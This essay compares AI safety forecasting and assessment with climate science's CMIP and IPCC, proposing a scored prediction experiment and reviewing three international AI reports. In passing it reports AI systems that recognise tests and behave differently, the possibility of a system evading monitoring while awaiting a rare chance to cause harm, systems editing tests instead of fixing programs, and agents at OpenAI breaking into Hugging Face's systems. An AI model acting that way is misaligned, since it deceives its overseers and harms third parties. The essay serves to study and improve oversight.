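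Developers can also change a system in response to measurement. If a group predicts that a chatbot will flatter its users and the developer retrains it before release, the retrained chatbot's behavior does not show that the prediction was wrong. Groups can easily avoid this problem by making predictions about one frozen version, just as a climate projection applies to one scenario. Developers might also train later systems on published test questions, so some questions have to stay private. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private for use in future evaluations. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

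If a system recognises tests, research groups could predict how much more often it will break a certain rule in real work than in a test. Developers already monitor their systems in real use, and OpenAI's monitoring revealed some of Sol's incidents. A developer could release the two rates without releasing private conversations. In a 2025 experiment, Tim Hua and colleagues instead altered the internal activity of a system that recognised tests to make it act as though it were in real use.

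These answers work only for behaviour that happens often enough for researchers to count it. A system might behave well both in tests and in ordinary use while waiting for a rare opportunity to do serious harm. No record of past use would contain that event, and METR says that ordinary testing before release can't rule out a system that has learned to evade monitoring. Nothing in climate science prepares researchers for such a system, so the comparison with CMIP fails here.

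### A small common experiment

A trial on ordinary behaviour could start small, with three or more developers each supplying one or two frozen versions of their systems and promising to keep them available. A separate team would add a few systems with newly planted behaviours. It couldn't simply reuse the behaviours from AuditBench, because the answers are public.

The organisers would write perhaps 200 questions about rates, such as how often, in 500 attempts at a given task, a system will edit the tests instead of fixing the program. Each question would state exactly what counts, including what counts as cheating. All the groups would receive the same documents and access, and, as in CMIP, they could use any method they liked. They would register their predictions, with a short explanation, before anyone ran the tests.

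Existing work mostly lacks this last step. Bowman and colleagues reported what the systems did but had no earlier predictions to compare with the results. This matters because researchers who have already seen a result can nearly always explain why they should have expected it.

Rates are better than single events, just as climate averages are better than single years, because averaging reduces the effect of chance. If a system's true rate is 5%, the rate observed in 500 attempts will typically be within about one percentage point of it. Chance in the outcome would then do little to push every group's errors in the same direction, so a high correlation between two groups' errors would be good evidence that they share a mistake. The organisers could use the average correlation in the formula for the effective number to calculate how many independent opinions a dozen groups amount to.

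A simple score is the squared difference between the predicted and observed rates, averaged over the questions. If the observed rate is 5%, a prediction of 8% scores 0.0009 and one of 20% scores 0.0225. This works badly for rare behaviour because predictions of 0.1% and 1% get nearly the same score, even though a tenfold difference in the rate of sabotage matters a lot. Questions about rare behaviour would need many more attempts and a score based on ratios.

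The organisers should also enter a simple baseline prediction that each system will behave exactly as its predecessor did. If no group can beat this baseline, their methods add nothing on these questions, however well the groups agree. The planted behaviours need a separate score because no predecessor exists and the task is to name the behaviour.

Afterwards, a team that had made no predictions would publish all the predictions, along with the transcripts and the scoring program. Much of this has been done before. METR has published the analysis code and raw data for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and Sheshadri and colleagues released their systems and training data. Bowman and colleagues expect open release of test materials to scale better than direct cooperation between companies. Permission to publish is a bigger obstacle. For example, OpenAI had the right to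 review and approve METR's report on Sol before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but for a shared archive, developers would have to give up that right in advance for the agreed results.

Groups would also need a reason to take part, since a poor score is embarrassing and a good one may only show luck. Archiving every group's predictions, including the odd ones, would help with both problems. A prediction that looks silly for this year's systems may prove accurate for the next, and a second round would show whether success in the first was more than luck. If a group's score on one generation of AI systems barely predicts its score on the next, a good record on today's systems will be no reason to trust its predictions about more dangerous ones.

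## Whether AI safety could have an assessment body like the IPCC

Few officials would read an archive of scored predictions about AI systems, just as few download CMIP simulations, so somebody has to assess the evidence for them. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC, in which independent experts would tell governments what AI systems can do and what is likely to come next. Three groups now do parts of that job.

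| | Who writes the text | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, for comparison | Authors whom elected lead scientists choose | Approve the summary line by line |
| International AI Safety Report | A team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | Nothing once they have appointed the experts |
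| Singapore Consensus | Lead writers, with over 100 contributors | Singapore hosts it, and some officials contribute as individuals |

No government approves any of the three AI texts, so the writers can work faster and no delegate can delete an awkward chart. But governments can also more easily ignore a text they haven't approved.

### How each group treats disagreement

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for the International AI Safety Report. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The United States is not among the 29, although American companies build many of the leading AI systems.

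In their summary, Bengio and colleagues call three futures plausible by 2030 without saying which is most likely: AI progress could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Emissions scenarios have no probabilities either, but emissions depend on political choices. Whether a shortage of data or electricity will hold back AI progress is partly a factual question, and experts could put odds on it. Their disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any particular writer, so a reader can't tell who doubts which claims.

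The UN panel comes closest to the original proposal. An AFP story on SpaceDaily says it aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for global warming. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members the following February from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members come from 37 countries and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Bengio chairs the panel jointly with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its mandate excludes military AI, and it can inform policy but not recommend it.

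The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, after three months of work. The panel says its task is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. But according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. That rule keeps out weak claims but can also exclude the questions that most divide experts. The panel adds that no member need endorse every point, but it does not identify the points that members rejected.

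One passage on jobs shows how a report can obscure a disagreement between studies. The panel reports that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers one age group, so the two studies may not have measured the same thing. Near the end of the report, the panel says more cautiously that current research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market. IPCC authors would probably have rated the agreement between the studies as low in the first passage too.

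The Singapore Consensus is narrower. It came out of a conference in April 2025, and a second conference in May 2026 led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Its contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The lead writers report a high level of agreement, but only about which research deserves priority. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of an AI system at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can both want better tests for it, so they can sign the same list while still disagreeing about the risk.

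### Three reports, but not three independent opinions

All three groups warn that AI systems can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups share people and sources. Bengio leads or co-leads two of them and sits on the steering committee of the third. Two of the three lead writers of the new Singapore edition also worked on the Safety Report, and two other members of the UN panel advised its writers. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report as evidence.

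The IPCC's chapter on climate sensitivity had the same difficulty, and a rule against such overlap would exclude many of the best-qualified people. But a minister who receives three documents with the same warning should look at the experiments they cite rather than count the documents.

### Too slow for the subject

The most common worry about copying the IPCC is that it is slow. Its last two assessments of physical science appeared eight years apart. The UN panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length grows three- to eightfold in a year, so even an annual report would be badly out of date by the time the next one appeared.

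The panel's range of "four to seven months" can also make a large disagreement among the experts look small. Over two years, doubling every seven months gives an elevenfold increase, while doubling every four months gives a 64-fold one.

Short updates are the obvious remedy, and both bodies already publish them. The second interim update to the Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), appeared in November 2025, three months before the full edition. The UN panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into its systems. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", whereas an IPCC chapter goes through at least two rounds of review.

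Speed also gives a panel more freedom over what to write about. In July the panel listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among its planned topics, but its first brief covered none of them. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the choice of incident and to how the panel presented it. They argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical alignment problem, and so drew attention away from the company's legal liability.

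The criticism of the framing is only partly fair. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the incident. It also lists three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets the agent act. But the panel then describes the training of AI agents as the graver concern, and doesn't say how confident it is in either explanation. Giving a confidence level for each would have answered much of the criticism.

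The objection to the choice of topic is harder to answer. Governments approve the outline of an IPCC report before anyone writes it, which is slow but leaves little doubt about why a subject is included. A panel that responds to events could publish its criteria for choosing topics, which would take almost no time.

### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

The IPCC lets its authors use only work that others can check, which suits a field with a public archive of simulations. According to the UN panel, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. An AI panel that applied the IPCC's rule strictly would have to leave out some of the most important evidence. If it relaxed the rule and relied on companies' private assurances, it could repeat the IPCC's mistake with the Himalayan glaciers.

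Bringing company employees into the process does not solve this. They took part in the Singapore conference, and several companies reviewed the Safety Report, but an employee who knows of an unpublished result usually can't disclose it. The employer also has an interest in how the text turns out.

A better arrangement is to give outside evaluators access to AI systems and have them publish their findings, which the panel can then cite. The UN panel wants this access to go beyond ordinary conversation with a system. For example, some tests of whether a system is being honest use its internal activity, which outsiders cannot see if the company keeps the model closed.

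The Hugging Face brief suggests that this can work. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* says the panel reported that around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had published the same figures in August after its own investigation. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI let it, and an assessment based on voluntary access will have the least information about the companies that refuse.

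UN Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged experts from AI companies and government safety institutes to work with the panel. Twenty-two countries went further in a September declaration, calling for governments to consider an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Such an institution would be closer to an inspectorate than to the IPCC, which makes no measurements of its own. Separating inspection from assessment has the advantage of letting a panel judge the inspectors' work as well as the companies'.

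### No equivalent of climate sensitivity

Climate scientists could combine very different kinds of evidence because a simple energy balance related each kind to climate sensitivity. Alignment researchers have no such theory. The closest they have to a common quantity is perhaps the time horizon, which can change twentyfold depending on the rule for scoring cheating.

Choosing what to assess is also partly political. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, disputes that a panel can be strictly scientific when it has to decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk. He is right that evidence alone can't decide this, and the same is true when IPCC authors choose which kinds of damage to study. This is a reason to state those choices openly, but it doesn't make the resulting findings unscientific.

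An assessment does not need a central number. Much of what the IPCC publishes consists of separate findings, each with its own confidence level. A panel on AI could rate each of the three conditions for losing control separately. It might have high confidence that some agents pursue goals their developers did not intend, medium confidence that present safeguards would stop most of them, and low confidence in any statement about agents several years from now. These ratings are only an illustration, but readers could use them to see which part of the argument is weakest.

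A more serious danger is that a panel will agree before the evidence justifies it. The range for climate sensitivity survived for decades partly because scientists and officials had got used to it. AI researchers feel more pressure than climate scientists did in 1979, because governments want advice now. A climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, points out that climate scientists spent years building a consensus and that AI safety advocates might not have the time. But a panel can establish and report that forty experts are split, and on which assumption, in far less time than it would take to bring them to one view.

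### Expert forecasts as a test case

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, would be hard for any such panel to assess. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from AI experts and from forecasters with strong records. The experts' median year for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, and the strong forecasters' median was 2047. The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects its milestones much sooner.

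The two groups are predicting different events. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. One of the AI Futures Project's milestones is a system that could do all of an AI company's programming. A system might do that and still be a mediocre judge or diplomat, so one person could expect automated programming in 2030 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

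The remaining disagreement is about how quickly the second event would follow the first. The AI Futures Project expects a short gap because it thinks automated programmers would speed up AI research itself. Someone who thinks researchers mostly wait for computing power and experimental results would expect a longer one. An assessment panel could make this disagreement visible by asking both sides when they expect each milestone.

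The 2050 estimate is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which a headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, so the survey implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and the year by which AGI becomes more likely than not is later. This is approximate because the two medians come from separate questions and may belong to different experts.

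The institute has reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This has some support from the UN panel, which says AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted.

This doesn't imply that AGI will arrive before 2050, because benchmarks may be easier than the work they are supposed to represent. A forecaster could underestimate AI's test scores and still be right about its ability to do the work of lawyers and diplomats.

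The institute's finding is still a strong argument against publishing the median alone. Suppose five experts expect AGI in 2030, 2033, 2050, 2070 and 2090. The median is 2050, and it would still be 2050 if the first two had answered 2045 and 2048. A government that needs five years to set up an inspectorate should act very differently in the two cases. The early forecasts are especially important to publish if the typical expert has also underestimated the speed of progress on questions that can already be scored.

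A panel could publish each forecast anonymously, with the forecaster's record on short-term questions. Analysts could then check whether the people who best predicted benchmark results also expect AGI sooner, and whether they remain more accurate than the others over time. Meanwhile, the panel could lower the probability attached to the experts' range, as the IPCC did with the models' range in 2013. For example, if the middle 80% of forecasts in a survey runs from 2032 to 2085, the panel might report that range with less than 80% confidence and explain that the experts' known errors make an earlier date more likely than the survey suggests.

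*Notes from the other existential risk* compares the interest in when AGI will arrive with the 1.5°C target, which many people came to see as a cliff edge although climate science never described one. AI may have no cliff edge either. Agents broke into Hugging Face without meeting anyone's strict definition of AGI, and a government that had planned only for AGI in 2050 would have had nothing ready.

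### What could be borrowed separately

A panel can adopt some of the IPCC's practices without its structure, and the easiest to adopt is stating confidence levels. In its executive summary, the UN panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but "may" could mean a chance of one in ten thousand or one in three. A minister would learn more even from an IPCC-style rating of "limited evidence, low agreement".

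Probabilities need more care, because readers often misunderstand the IPCC's terms for them, such as "likely". An AI panel should print the number beside the word and give probabilities only for events that someone can check. It would have an advantage over the IPCC, because many statements about what AI systems will do can be scored within a year or two. The panel could then find out whether events it calls likely happen about as often as the stated probability implies.

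The IPCC lets governments record their dissent when they approve a text. The UN panel would have to adapt this because governments don't approve its texts, but its forty members could vote on each main finding. At present, a finding that 38 members support and one that 27 support might both appear as "broad consensus", or the second might not appear at all. Publishing the count would show the difference. Lobbyists would quote the minority, and employers or governments might put pressure on members whose names appeared, so the panel may do better to publish numbers and short anonymous reasons.

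The Safety Report could also easily adopt the IPCC's practice of publishing review comments with the writers' answers. Bengio and colleagues say that the report's writers consider reviewers' feedback and include it where appropriate. Publishing the comments and answers would let outsiders see which objections the writers rejected and why, which would be particularly useful for comments from AI companies. For a brief that has to appear within weeks, the panel could publish the comments afterwards and issue a corrected version.

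Line-by-line approval by governments is much less attractive. It gives the IPCC's findings weight in climate negotiations, but governments are not yet negotiating a comparable treaty on AI safety. A panel that waited for such approval would lose the speed that makes its short briefs useful. If governments do begin to negotiate binding rules, they could approve a short summary while the panel keeps publishing its own assessments without their approval.
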